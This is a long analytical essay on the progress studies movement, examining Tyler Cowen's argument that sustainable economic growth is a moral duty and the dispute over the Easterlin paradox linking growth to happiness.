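# Progress studies and the moral case for economic growth

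## Who are the progress studies writers, and what do they claim?

Progress studies is a movement of economists, technologists and writers who study why living standards rise and how to make them rise faster. They share the view that material progress, meaning gains in science, technology, industry and wealth, is good because it makes human lives better, and that a society should therefore try to have more of it. Jason Crawford calls this view techno-humanism in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, an essay series he finished in 2025, and summarizes it as "material progress leads to human progress".

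Belief in progress is much older than the movement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* (2011), doctrines of progress first appeared in 18th-century Europe and flourished in the 19th century. Many theorists abandoned them in the 20th, after two world wars, the Holocaust and the use of nuclear weapons. The philosophers who held these doctrines thought that improvement would continue, which the present movement does not promise. Crawford (2019) points out that almost all progress came in the last 500 years, although people have had writing for 5,000, and that societies have regressed before. Science and government declined after the fall of Rome, and China destroyed its own naval capacity in the 1400s. If progress can stop, people need to study what sustains it.

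Three people did much to shape the argument. Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University. Patrick Collison is cofounder and chief executive of the payments company Stripe. Jason Crawford is a software engineer and startup founder who now writes about progress for a living.

### The 2019 article

The movement got its name in July 2019 from an article in *The Atlantic*, *We Need a New Science of Progress*. Collison and Cowen (2019) define progress as "the combination of economic, technological, scientific, cultural, and organizational advancement" that has raised standards of living over the past couple of centuries. They open with the reformers who founded or rebuilt many American universities in the late 19th century, borrowing from the German model, and treat this as a successful precedent for deliberately making a country better at producing knowledge.

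Much of their case rests on compound growth. If living standards improve by 1 percent a year, they write, children will be 35 percent better off as adults than their parents. At 3 percent a year, they will be about 2.5 times better off. (The figures fit a generation of thirty years, over which living standards would multiply by 1.35 and 2.43.) Cowen made the same point over a longer span in a November 2019 conversation that his podcast released as *Mark Zuckerberg Interviews Patrick Collison and Tyler Cowen*. After a bit more than a century, a country that gives up one percentage point of annual growth has a third of the income it could have had. Cowen compared this to the gap between the United States and Mexico, and called it an "invisible crisis" because the loss doesn't feel large in any single year.

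Both men think the loss is already happening. Collison told Zuckerberg that American productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1920 and 1970 and by about 0.4 percent in recent years. Meanwhile, he said, the number of scientists, the number of papers and the money spent on research had risen by a factor of 50 to 100, with at best constant returns in applied measures such as life expectancy and crop yields. He suggested that discoveries may be getting harder to make, or that the institutions that fund and organize research may have got worse. The difference matters because better institutions can do only so much about a shortage of easy discoveries. Collison granted that the difficulty of discovery may account for a significant part of the slowdown, but argued that nobody should rule out the institutional explanation.

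Collison and Cowen complain in the article that relevant research is scattered across disciplines. One of their examples, reprinted on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, is talent. Someone who wants to know how to find and train gifted students has to read psychologists on tests, sociologists on networks, education researchers on talent searches and economists on the backgrounds of inventors. These researchers may not go to the same conferences or publish in the same journals. Collison and Cowen want the new field to get them working on shared problems and to turn that work into action. In an essay for the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason, the technology policy writer Adam Thierer quotes their description of progress studies as "closer to medicine than biology", because its purpose is to treat and not only to understand.

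As examples of what a treatment might look like, Collison cited randomized trials in India and Mexico in which researchers taught firms better management practices and the firms did better. He also cited Pierre Azoulay of MIT, who compared similar scientists with and without grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a funder that gives longer and more open-ended support. The grantees were about twice as likely to write a paper in the top 1 percent by citations. Zuckerberg objected that the institute picks many of the best people to begin with, which is a fair concern about any such comparison. The management trials are better evidence because firms were randomly chosen for the training.

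If "progress" covers only the advances that raised living standards, saying that progress is good adds little. Readers of Thierer's essay argued over this. One offered "real, desirable, and possible" as the movement's basic creed about progress, and another answered that calling good things desirable is close to a tautology. Crawford gives the claim more content in an essay on the meanings of the word. He distinguishes material, social and human progress and treats them as parts of one whole, though he adds that they do not always move together. He assumes that when people can do more, their lives generally turn out better, and that premise is worth debating because it could be false.

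### The early objections

Many academics disliked the article. José Luis Ricón, a blogger sympathetic to the proposal, recalls on his site Nintil that historians and anthropologists spent several days on Twitter mocking Collison and Cowen for reinventing existing disciplines. The main objection was that scholars have long studied these questions.

In Project Syndicate, the economist Diane Coyle accepted the objection but partly sided with the proposal. "Armies of economists", she wrote, already study why technology clusters form, why the Industrial Revolution happened when it did and why some organizations are more productive than others. Yet she thought Collison and Cowen "are on to something", because universities reward academics for specializing in ever-narrower areas, which makes it hard to work across departments and leaves some large questions with little attention. Her example, drawn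 from the economic historian Carl Frey, was why early industrial automation hurt the typical worker while mass production in the mid-20th century came with high employment and widely shared prosperity. Coyle also asked what Collison and Cowen mean by progress and who experiences it, and argued that real GDP growth is no longer adequate as the standard indicator because it omits much of what people value.

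Scholars of the history and philosophy of science wrote a more hostile reply in The Conversation. They traced the study of progress back to the 17th century, citing Joseph Glanvill, a fellow of the Royal Society who promised in 1668 to chart the advancement of knowledge to encourage more of it. They saw little in the *Atlantic* article that Glanvill had not already proposed. Their deeper objection was to the words "successful" and "progress", which in their view have often served as excuses for colonial expropriation and social exclusion. "Progress towards what? Success for whom?" they asked. They pointed to Eric Ash's history of the 17th-century draining of the English fens, a technical project that destroyed local environments and ways of life, and noted that the climate crisis began with the Industrial Revolution. A contributor to Lady Science's *Progress Studies and other Merry-Go-Rounds*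 added that believers in progress tend to excuse past horrors, such as experiments on enslaved women, as regrettable steps toward a greater good.

Cowen replied on his blog that he and Collison had discussed earlier work in at least nine paragraphs of a short article. Collison later said that the headline's "new science of progress" was "not exactly what we're saying", and that they mainly wanted existing work to get more attention and more people. That concession makes the dispute over novelty much less important, since an old field can still deserve more effort.

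The question of who benefits is harder to put aside. Ricón answers that medicine also assumes some states are better than others, and that people dispute its values too. Some deaf people oppose cochlear implants as an attack on deaf culture, and psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a disorder. He argues that a field can work toward a contested goal so long as most people share most of it. This defense is reasonable up to a point, but the psychiatric example also counts against it, because the profession was wrong about what needed curing. A participant in the discussion of Thierer's essay objected to the comparison on the grounds that nobody campaigns against health, while plenty of people doubt that material progress is desirable at all. Progress writers therefore have to defend their goal in a way that doctors do not.

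### What each writer contributes

Cowen supplies the moral philosophy in *Stubborn Attachments*, which came out in October 2018, nine months before the *Atlantic* article. By his own account, he worked on the book for about twenty years. Cowen (2018) argues that a society should maximize sustainable economic growth while respecting human rights. By sustainable he means growth that can continue because it does not endanger the civilization that produces it. He wants growth in "Wealth Plus", his measure of the value a society produces, which counts leisure and the environment as well as GDP. Cowen also runs Emergent Ventures, a grant program with a single layer of approval, which he designed to take risks on projects that may need thirty or forty years to produce results.

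Collison called for a field and provided much of the backing. His company's publishing arm, Stripe Press, released Cowen's book. Collison describes the *Atlantic* article as in some ways a sequel to an earlier piece he wrote with the scientist Michael Nielsen, and he keeps a public list of responses to it, both favorable and unfavorable. The list also includes early projects that grew out of the article, such as the online magazine *Works in Progress* and a newsletter on innovation by the economist Matt Clancy.

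Crawford built the movement's main institution and has written its fullest statement of doctrine. He began blogging about the history of technology in 2017. When the article appeared, he had just left a job, and he asked his readers to help pay for a sabbatical. In August 2021 he launched a nonprofit to study progress (The Christian Science Monitor, *Can a philosophy of progress make more possible?*, 2021), which is now the Roots of Progress Institute. In *2025 in review*, Crawford (2025) describes its growth from "a guy and his blog" to a body with an annual conference, a summer program for high school students and 74 current and former writing fellows. One fellow, Dean Ball, helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke at the 2025 conference.

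In *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, Crawford tries to give all this a theory. He argued in *Announcing The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* that movements begin with practice but need a shared doctrine to hold together, an idea he took from the economic historian Joel Mokyr. He published the 21 essays online in 2024 and 2025, and in December 2025 he announced that MIT Press would publish a revised version. A bookseller now lists it under a new title, *The Progress Manifesto*, to be published on May 4, 2027.

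### Three claims that often run together

The shared claim at the head of this section combines three claims: growth has improved lives, more growth would improve them further, and pursuing growth is a moral duty. Each needs its own support, and a reader can accept the first without the others. Someone might agree that industrialization lifted billions out of poverty but think that rich countries now have enough. Another reader might welcome further growth and still deny that it is wrong to prefer a quieter life.

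All three writers hold that growth has improved lives, and their evidence is strongest for this claim. Collison, who was born in 1988, told Zuckerberg that in his lifetime global life expectancy had risen by about six years, infant mortality had fallen by more than half, and the number of people in extreme poverty had dropped by more than a billion. Crawford calls the progress of the last few centuries "about the greatest thing ever to happen to humanity" in *How innovation reshaped human life in just a few generations*. Zuckerberg cautioned that averages hide differences between places, since most of the escape from poverty took place in China and poverty had increased in some places, but this limits the claim rather than overturning it.

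The historical claim also looks stronger on some measures than on others. Economists usually measure growth by GDP per person, the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year divided by its population. Collison considers it "a pretty good first approximation" of progress but says the two are different. Survival and health are closer to what people care about. The claim is much harder to defend using subjective well-being, which is how happy or satisfied with life people say they are in surveys.

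They also agree that more growth would make lives better still, but with qualifications. Cowen told Zuckerberg that growth is not always a positive, but that he would rather face serious problems such as debt, climate change and global poverty with more resources than with fewer. Collison conceded that some kinds of progress do harm and named climate change as the main example. Crawford says people today are "desperately poor" compared with what they could be in a hundred years. The record since 1800 supports this forecast only in part. Clean water and enough food did a great deal for people who had neither, but the next doubling of income may not do as much for people who have both. Not every technology helps, either. One critic in the discussion of Thierer's essay wanted to speed up beneficial technologies and slow dangerous ones, as governments have tried to do with nuclear and biological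 weapons, an objection that matters a good deal for AI.

The writers differ more on duty, at least in how much argument they offer. Collison said in the Zuckerberg conversation that "there is a moral imperative to this kind of progress", added that he and Cowen were not the first to say so, and moved on. Crawford was even quicker in 2019, writing that to know the historical facts and to care about human life and happiness "is to see progress as ...". He inferred a further duty to understand the causes of progress. The step to a moral imperative is too quick as it stands. If something did people good in the past, that is a reason to want more of it, but a duty requires some account of how strong that reason is and what may override it. Many in the movement do without such an account. After a conference on its moral foundations, with participants ranging from utilitarians to individualists,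 Thierer concluded that people can agree on the importance of progress without sharing a philosophy.

Cowen tries to supply the missing account. He is a pluralist, meaning he thinks several things, such as happiness, beauty, knowledge and justice, are good in themselves. He gives consequences great weight but is not a strict consequentialist, who would hold that the rightness of an act or policy depends only on how good its consequences are. In a passage that the writer Derek Sivers copied into his notes on *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen asks whether we must work out that a wife's suffering exceeds her husband's pleasure before we condemn him for beating her. He thinks not, and so he does not let such calculations override human rights. This gives him an answer to the charge in *Lady Science* that believers in progress will excuse any horror for the sake of a greater good, but he still has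 to explain why growth should outweigh nearly everything else.

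## How does Cowen argue that growth is a moral duty?

Cowen's case for putting growth ahead of nearly everything else starts from an old problem in economics: how to judge a policy that helps some people and hurts others. Cowen, in *The Case for the Longer Term*, condensed *Stubborn Attachments* into a short essay in January 2019. It opened a debate on Cato Unbound, an online forum of the libertarian Cato Institute. His argument has six steps:

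1. Most policies make some people better off and others worse off, so it is hard to rank them.
2. Life in a much richer society is better for almost everyone, so this comparison is easy.
3. What should grow is Wealth Plus, which is broader than GDP.
4. Small differences in the growth rate compound into very large differences in wealth.
5. The well-being of future people matters as much as the well-being of people alive now.
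6. A society should therefore maximize sustainable growth, as long as it respects absolute human rights.

### Comparing whole societies

Economists call a change that benefits someone and harms nobody a Pareto improvement, and almost no real policy qualifies. Kenneth Arrow also proved, in his impossibility theorem, that no rule meeting a few reasonable-looking conditions can combine everyone's rankings of the options into one consistent ranking for society.

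Cowen avoids this problem by comparing societies with very different living standards. He thinks nearly everyone would do better in Denmark than in Burkina Faso, and better in Denmark today than in the Denmark of 1930. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), he told Wiblin, of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, that a society with three to five times the standard of living is obviously the better one. If so, he reasons, people can also endorse the choices that lead to that society.

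Cowen illustrates this with the Crusonia plant, an imaginary crop he borrows from the economist Frank Knight. It grows by, say, 5 percent a year without any tending. Another plant may be prettier, but if it dies after a month, the Crusonia plant's yield will eventually outweigh that advantage. Cowen's advice is "when in doubt choose the Crusonia plant," and he thinks a well-run economy is the closest real equivalent.

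A reviewer for the Cato Institute doubts that this avoids Arrow's problem, because people would first have to agree on what counts as wealth. That seems too strict when one society is many times richer than the other, since Denmark is wealthier than Burkina Faso by almost any definition. A bigger difficulty is that the people who lose from growth and the people who benefit from it often live at different times. Cowen notes that British workers often saw no significant rise in real wages until the 1840s, decades into the Industrial Revolution. A weaver who lost his trade in 1800 got little out of his great-grandchildren's prosperity. Somebody still has to weigh his loss against their gain, which is the kind of judgment Cowen wanted to avoid. Cowen conceded to Wiblin that his argument is "a little oddly collectivist."

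### What should grow

Along with leisure and the environment, Cowen counts unpaid work at home toward Wealth Plus. A fourteen-hour workday might raise GDP for a while, but it would cost people their free time and wear them out. (The Cato reviewer would prefer the name "Income Plus", since wealth is a stock and Cowen is describing a flow.)

The growth also has to last. Cowen counts the Shah of Iran's forced modernization as a failure despite its high growth rates, because it ended in a revolution and the economy then went backward in many ways. He cites the writer Michael Shermer's informal list of sixty civilizations, which lasted 402.6 years on average. Those since the fall of Rome averaged only 304.5 years. Cowen admits that these averages depend heavily on what one counts as a civilization, but they do show that prosperous societies can collapse.

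Cowen's broad definition of Wealth Plus helps him answer some critics. The economist Amartya Sen emphasizes what people can do with their lives, and points to the Indian state of Kerala, which has good health and education despite low incomes. Cowen replies that health counts toward Wealth Plus, so Kerala is richer than its GDP suggests. He adds that many Keralans work in the Gulf states and send money home.

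The first part of that reply creates a problem. If Cowen can add any benefit to the measure, "maximize Wealth Plus" comes close to meaning "do the most good", and few people need persuading of that. Comment's *The Elusive Common Good* complains that the concept keeps changing as he adds to it. His historical figures, however, are for ordinary income. He justifies using them by saying that measured wealth and Wealth Plus have moved together closely in the past. The argument therefore depends on ordinary economic growth being a good guide to the broader good, which is a factual claim that could stop being true.

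### Compounding

An economy that grows faster by a fixed amount *d* each year will, after *t* years, be roughly (1 + *d*)^*t* times as rich as it would otherwise have been. Cowen uses the example of an extra two percentage points, which would make income three times as high after about 55 years (1.02^55.5 = 3.0). If the United States had grown one percentage point less each year from 1870 to 1990, the period of his comparison with Mexico, Americans would have ended up about 3.3 times poorer (1.01^120 = 3.3). In the book, he calculates that going from $500 a person to $25,000 takes just over eighty years at 5 percent annual growth and 393 years at 1 percent.

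These calculations assume that a policy changes the growth rate permanently, and economists disagree about which policies can. In the standard model, named after Robert Solow, only faster technological progress raises growth in the long run. An economy that loses factories in a war eventually grows back to its old path. In models of increasing returns, which economists associate with Paul Romer, a bigger economy produces more ideas and so grows faster. A loss today therefore leaves the economy poorer in every later year.

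Cowen argues, without choosing between the models, that if there is some chance that gains and losses compound, most policies have an expected effect on long-run growth. He also applies the distinction to climate change, where he would worry more about recurring storms than about the one-time cost of moving coastal towns.

This is a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, but it reduces the estimated gains. Suppose a reform has a one-in-ten chance of adding a percentage point to annual growth for 120 years and otherwise does nothing. The expected gain is then about 23 percent of income, compared with 230 percent if success were certain. Cowen also says economists know much more about what damages growth than about what would significantly raise it.

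### Why the future counts in full

Compounding only supports a duty if benefits in the distant future matter now. Economists usually discount them. Cowen (2007), in *Caring about the Distant Future*, starts from a standard formula for the discount rate, which in simplified form is

ρ = δ + η*g*

Here δ is pure time preference, or how much less people value a benefit just because it comes later. The term *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With δ at 1 percent, η at 1 and growth at 2 percent, the discount rate is 3 percent.

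Cowen accepts discounting for money, because a dollar invested today can become more than a dollar next year, but nobody can invest well-being this way. He therefore sets δ aside when comparing generations and replaces the second term with rough judgments about how well off different people are.

He supports this mainly by showing what discounting future lives would imply. At a discount rate of 5 percent, one life today counts as much as about 17,000 lives in 200 years (1.05^200) and 39 billion lives in 500 years. In a 1992 paper, Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the point by asking readers to imagine learning at 21 that they must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert.

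Impatience and uncertainty, two common defenses of discounting, do little to justify it. People who are not yet born are not waiting for their benefits, so impatience does not apply to them. Cowen agrees that one should allow for risk, but he separates risk from time, since a distant benefit may be no less certain than one that comes somewhat sooner. He also imagines astronauts who fly close to the speed of light and return millions of years later, having hardly aged. It would be strange to give them less fuel for a safe landing because they were due back so late.

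These arguments make a strong case against giving a person's well-being less weight because of when it occurs, but a weaker case for maximizing growth. Someone can care equally about people in 2200 and still think they will need less help.

Besides writing a paper with Parfit, Cowen wrote *Stubborn Attachments* partly in response to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which asked whether judging acts by their consequences could yield coherent advice. An appendix to Parfit's book argued for a social discount rate of zero, but the book didn't discuss economic growth. Cowen tries to work out what follows from combining a zero discount rate with economic growth.

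### Acting without knowing the consequences

Concern for the distant future raises a problem, because almost any act has huge effects that nobody can predict. Stopping at a yellow light, for example, changes the timing of other people's days and so, eventually, which children they conceive. Those children later have children of their own, one of whom may become a dictator.

The philosopher James Lenman uses this to cast doubt on judging acts by their consequences. In his example, Allied commanders on D-Day must choose between two beaches and have no military reason to prefer either, but landing at one will break a dog's leg. Because the future of civilization depends on the choice in unknown ways, the dog's leg seems a very weak reason to pick the other beach.

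Cowen accepts this about the dog. He then replaces the dog with a hundred innocent civilians, and the choice becomes obvious even though the distant effects are just as unknown. He compares small benefits to a newly discovered piano piece by Beethoven. For someone who already thought Beethoven and Mozart roughly equal, two more minutes of music would not settle which was better. A benefit has to be large to rise above what he calls the "froth" of uncertainty, and he thinks the benefits of sustained growth are large enough.

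But growth differs from saving the hundred civilians, which does a great deal of good at once. An extra half point of growth does little in its first year, and most of its value comes later, when the uncertainty is greatest. Cowen gives a better answer in his Cato Unbound essay, where he recommends investing in good institutions, norms and rules because they are likely to be useful in many different futures. For example, courts that enforce contracts fairly should be useful whoever happens to be born.

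### The limits that rights impose

Cowen also uses uncertainty to defend human rights. If killing a baby would raise national income by $5 billion, a simple calculation might favor the killing, since economists usually value a life at a few million dollars. Cowen replies that the murder is certain, while the $5 billion is somewhere among a mass of unknown consequences. He thinks this makes it easier to refuse. But if aliens would otherwise destroy the earth, he would probably kill the baby, because refusing would leave no future to be uncertain about.

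So Cowen calls rights absolute in the essay but only nearly absolute in the book. His argument from uncertainty also proves more than he wants, because if uncertainty makes $5 billion negligible, it should make many ordinary gains from growth negligible too. He also bases rights on intuition. He told Wiblin that some acts are too horrible to commit, and that rights serve in the book as "a kind of placeholder."

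Cowen conceded in the same interview that letting people die may sometimes violate their rights, even when nobody has attacked them. If poor people have a right to food and medicine, a society may have to redistribute far more than would maximize growth. The duty could be very demanding or fairly mild, depending on which rights people have, and Cowen does not list them.

### Does the argument change anything?

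Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, argued in the Cato Unbound exchange that Cowen starts from radical premises and ends up recommending the world as it is. She compares him with Peter Singer, who argued that people who would save a child drowning in front of them should also give heavily to save children far away. Cowen extends the same concern to people who are distant in time, but concludes that people should work hard, save, love their families and keep the economy growing instead of giving their money away. Since nobody knows what the distant future needs, Callard thinks Cowen's advice amounts to carrying on roughly as before.

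Cowen answered that he wants governments to spend much less on the old and much more on the young, which neither major American party supports. The proposal is radical, but Callard attacked the reasoning behind it. In the book, Cowen asks why society should spend $4 million to save one life if it could add another for $10,000 by subsidizing births. He does not value a life at $10,000, but he thinks the possibility of replacement should lower the figure. Callard replied that one human being cannot replace another. She also pointed out that his argument is about what lives are worth and has little to do with growth. People might take more economic risks if they knew someone would care for them in old age.

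Cowen responded that governments have to compare lives when they set budgets. Callard said governments could ask how much care they owe each person, as she decides how much help to give each student without ranking the students' minds. Her argument is stronger than his. Cowen could have used a plainer argument from his book, that American government investment had fallen to about 3.6 percent of GDP from a postwar average of about 5 percent while benefits for the elderly stayed intact.

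Her larger charge is only half right. Cowen pointed out that nobody has reason to think current policy already maximizes growth. Eli Dourado, an entrepreneur who also took part, would allow denser building in productive cities, admit many more immigrants, relax safety rules for new technologies and pay for more basic research. Robin Hanson, an economist who reviewed the book, suggested twenty-year terms in Congress to make politicians take a longer view. The argument could therefore mean large reforms for governments, but it requires much less of individuals than Singer's does, although Cowen said in the exchange that most people should give away at least a tenth of their income.

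### Why make rich descendants richer?

Joshua Kim of Dartmouth College, who describes himself as a progressive, accepted that growth matters and that the left underrates it. He estimated that American GDP per person would rise from about $60,000 to about $90,000 by 2050 even with mediocre policies. He asked why he should support policies that would make his grandchildren richer still if they will be much richer than he is anyway. He preferred to share more of today's wealth, through measures such as better-funded community colleges and a $15 minimum wage, and was willing to give up some growth to do so.

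Cowen never directly answered the question about richer descendants. He said that good spending on education also raises growth, that he had written about specific policies elsewhere, and that global inequality had been falling for decades. He was willing to let inequality rise in some cases if the poor gained.

Cowen partly answers this in a footnote to his 2007 article, where he says that if rich people get less from additional wealth, one can allow for this directly without discounting the future as such. This concedes Kim's point in principle, but how much it matters depends on how fast the benefit of extra money falls as people get richer. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, doubling a rich person's income does as much good as doubling a poor person's, so growth remains as valuable as people get richer. If the benefit falls faster than that, each doubling does less good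 than the last.

A more convincing reply is that many people's descendants will not be rich. Growth in wealthy countries gives poorer ones new medicines, technologies and export markets. Cowen quotes an estimate by the economist Elhanan Helpman that a permanent, coordinated rise in research spending by 21 industrial countries would increase output in less-developed countries by 10.6 percent on average. This is a good reason to want growth that reaches the poor, but it gives Kim little reason to prefer a richer America for its own sake.

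Cowen argues that a society should redistribute wealth only up to the point that maximizes sustainable growth. Some redistribution passes this test, such as feeding malnourished children, who will then grow up to be more productive. To show that more equality now can leave the poor worse off later, he supposes that the rich earn 8 percent a year on their wealth and the poor earn 1 percent. If a fifth of the rich people's gains trickle down, the poor get 1.6 percent of that wealth a year, more than they would earn by holding it themselves.

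The example depends on the assumption that a fifth of the gain reaches the poor. If less than an eighth does, they would do better receiving the money directly. Cowen presents the numbers as an illustration, and he does not endorse large transfers to the rich, partly because they might violate rights. But he needs evidence on how much of the gain reaches the poor, and how soon, before he can tell Kim that a given program leaves them worse off.

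### Speed and survival

Wiblin is a leading figure in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He agreed with Cowen about the importance of the future but drew a different conclusion. In the interview, he asked why people should try to speed up growth when they could try to make sure that civilization survives.

Cowen's main reply was that growth and stability usually go together. A poor country may fall to a richer and nastier one, and a stagnant country has less to spend on defense, science or protection from asteroids. He said he cut much of the book's material on threats to human survival from earlier drafts because other authors had covered it. He also thought most people know how to contribute to growth, while few know how to help prevent a nuclear war. Wiblin objected that people already put plenty of effort into growth because they earn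 money from it, so someone who works on preventing war is likely to make more difference.

The two aims can also conflict. Wiblin's example was Stalin's Soviet Union, whose fast growth helped it become a nuclear power. Cowen answered that the same growth helped defeat the Nazis, which is true, but the world was lucky that the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange.

When growth and survival conflict, the case for putting survival first is stronger the longer the future is likely to be. Suppose that living standards eventually level off. Growth that brings this plateau forward by ten years adds, at most, about ten years of life at the highest level. If civilization would otherwise last another 10,000 years, cutting the chance of an imminent collapse by one percentage point is worth about a hundred such years. If it would last only 1,000 years, the two gains are about equal. Cowen expects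 humanity to last for centuries but not for 50,000 years, which may partly explain why he is less drawn to Wiblin's priority.

Dourado raised a similar problem on Cato Unbound. A gamble with equal chances of tripling the world's wealth and destroying civilization has an expected gain of 50 percent, yet hardly anyone would take it. Cowen said he would also refuse to play double or nothing with the galaxy at odds of 51 to 49, because extinction deserves special weight. But he offered no rule for how much growth a society should give up for safety, and without one, much of his conclusion depends on what counts as "sustainable." His claim that better institutions serve both growth and safety is plausible for courts and schools, but it helps less with a technology that makes people richer and also gives them a powerful weapon.

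### If the gains do not last

Cowen himself says the book's weakest point is that progress may tend to reverse, making improvements temporary. There would then be no Crusonia plants to look for. If the world were about to end, he writes, people might as well feed the hungry and throw a party. He also admits that growth may be bad for animals, because of factory farming and habitat loss, and that he does not know how to weigh their interests against human ones.

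Cowen replies to pessimists that his argument only requires growth to be possible. He told Wiblin that even if the chance of progress were 63 percent and the chance of decline 37 percent, progress would still dominate the calculation. He added that nobody can live with pessimism and that optimism may be partly self-fulfilling, though neither point is evidence that the gains will last.

The calculation works better for wealth than for well-being. Suppose each century brings a 37 percent chance of losing whatever people have gained. An improvement made today then has about a 10 percent chance of surviving for five centuries (0.63^5). The expected gain in wealth could still grow despite that risk, because at 2 percent growth wealth multiplies about sevenfold every hundred years. But Cowen also told Wiblin that he thinks human life could become perhaps twice as good and quite a bit longer, and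 he doubted that it could ever be a hundred times better. If he is right, the benefits to each person cannot keep compounding for centuries to offset the growing risk of losing them.

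## Does growth make people happier, and does the case depend on it?

Cowen assumes that people in a much richer society live better lives. One way to check this is to ask people how they rate their own lives. In the World Values Survey, which began in 1981, people rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10. In the Gallup World Poll, which began in 2005, they place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. Both surveys measure subjective well-being, which many researchers call "happiness".

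In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin noticed what economists now call the Easterlin paradox. At any one time, richer people report more happiness than poorer people, and people in richer countries report more than people in poorer ones. Over the long run, though, happiness does not rise faster in countries that grow faster. Happiness has still risen in many countries, but Easterlin thought growth was not the reason.

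*The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2020) explains the pattern mainly by social comparison. People judge their income against the incomes around them, so a raise makes someone happier if the neighbors don't get one too. When everyone's income rises, the standard of comparison rises as well. Hedonic adaptation may also contribute, since people get used to improvements. But happiness does fall when incomes fall in a recession, probably because people compare their income with what they used to earn and still have rent and debts to pay. So even if faster growth does not make people happier, a society has good reason to avoid economic decline.

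### The dispute over the data

The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers think there is no paradox. In their 2008 paper, *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, they used several data sets covering decades and found that happiness tended to rise within countries as their economies grew. They also found no income level beyond which richer countries stop being happier.

Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor accept that richer countries are happier, since that is half of the paradox. They object to the evidence on change over time. Happiness and income rise and fall together over the business cycle, so a short series can show a link even if the long-run trends are unrelated. Easterlin and O'Connor say that a 2012 update by Stevenson, Wolfers and a colleague left out the latest available round of the World Values Survey. The update also split European data, some of it covering thirty years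 or more, into ten-year segments. The objection to these segments is fair, because ten years may cover little more than one recovery.

Easterlin and O'Connor compared each country's trend in happiness with its average growth rate to see whether happiness rose more where growth was faster. They used 54 countries from the World Values Survey, with an average of 28 years of data, and 96 from Gallup, with an average of 14. Neither set showed a statistically significant link.

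The result depends on which countries are included. The World Values Survey test leaves out 13 formerly communist countries because surveys there began near the bottom of the 1990s economic collapse or after it. In Slovenia, for example, the surveys caught the recovery but missed the fall. Gallup started too late to catch the collapse anywhere, so the Gallup test leaves out all 27 countries that had moved away from socialism. Including these countries makes the estimated link between growth and happiness five times as strong in the World Values Survey and three times as strong in Gallup.

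Leaving out the 13 countries is defensible. As a group they had fast growth and fast-rising happiness, but the ones that grew faster did not gain more happiness. Something else they had in common, such as the end of a political upheaval, may have raised happiness in all of them. The exclusion is harder to defend in the Gallup data, where it also removes China, whose economy grew rapidly in the 1990s.

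The Gallup result also depends on how many years of data a country needs to be included. Easterlin and O'Connor required at least 12. When they lowered the minimum to 10, they gained eight countries, and a weak positive link between growth and happiness appeared even without the formerly communist countries. They attribute this to the shorter series. But the eight include Yemen, where income shrank by about 6 percent a year and happiness fell sharply, and Ivory Coast, where both rose quickly. A few extreme cases like these may instead have made a real link easier to see.

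O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, defends the exclusion and points to poor countries, where one would expect growth to help most. On O'Connor's figures, Nigeria's income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while life satisfaction fell, and India grew quickly while happiness stagnated. Russia and South Africa did become happier as they grew richer, but O'Connor treats them as likely exceptions because one was leaving communism and the other had ended apartheid. It is reasonable to allow for such circumstances, but the same allowance should apply to countries where happiness fell or stagnated. Easterlin blamed the fall in China's happiness in the 1990s on lost jobs and a shrinking safety net, which suggests that growth might have helped if the government had managed it better.

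### A thousand years for one point

In March 2022, Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that studies how to raise well-being, used the paradox to argue against Cowen in a talk at a workshop on the moral foundations of progress studies. Plant argued that if faster growth does not raise average well-being, a society cannot rely on growth and should look directly for what does. He asked the audience to imagine a country with an average life satisfaction of 6 out of 10 that raises its growth rate from 2 to 3 percent. Easterlin and O'Connor's estimates imply that the country would take about 1,000 years to reach 7 based on World Values Survey data, or 500 years based on Gallup data.

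These figures are less damaging than they sound. An extra percentage point of growth for *t* years raises the natural logarithm of income by about 0.01*t*. After 1,000 years, log income is about 10 units higher, so one point of satisfaction works out at 0.1 points per unit. The Gallup figure gives 0.2. (One unit of log income means multiplying income by about 2.7.)

Using Gallup data from more than 150 countries, Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026) found in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* that one extra unit of log income goes with 0.4 points more well-being across individuals, other things equal. Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers (2010) found in *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth* that the slope is roughly the same across countries as across individuals. If 0.4 is about right for countries too, an extra percentage point of annual growth would take 250 years to add one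 point of satisfaction, even if there were no paradox. The long-run estimates are a quarter to a half of what that slope implies, so the shortfall is real but much smaller than "a thousand years" suggests.

Crawford notes in *Why happiness is not the best indicator of well-being* that Canada's income per person, for example, has risen about thirtyfold in two centuries. That is an increase of 3.4 units of log income. It would have added about 0.3 points of satisfaction at 0.1 points per unit, and about 1.4 points at 0.4 per unit.

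The estimates are also very uncertain. The table converts Easterlin and O'Connor's results into points per unit of log income, with approximate 95 percent ranges based on their rounded standard errors.

| Survey and countries | Estimate | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, 54 countries | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.5 |
| World Values Survey, all 67 countries | 0.5 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
| Gallup, 96 countries | 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.8 |
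| Gallup, all 123 countries | 0.6 | 0.0 to 1.2 |

Every range includes 0.4, and the ranges that Easterlin and O'Connor prefer also include zero. The data therefore cannot show that faster growth does nothing for happiness, or that it does as much as the happiness gap between rich and poor would suggest. Plant was right that the evidence gives Cowen little support, but it does not show that Cowen is wrong. Plant thought the paradox was less certain for poor countries, partly because cash transfers to very poor people raise their well-being slightly for several years.

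### Have the scales moved?

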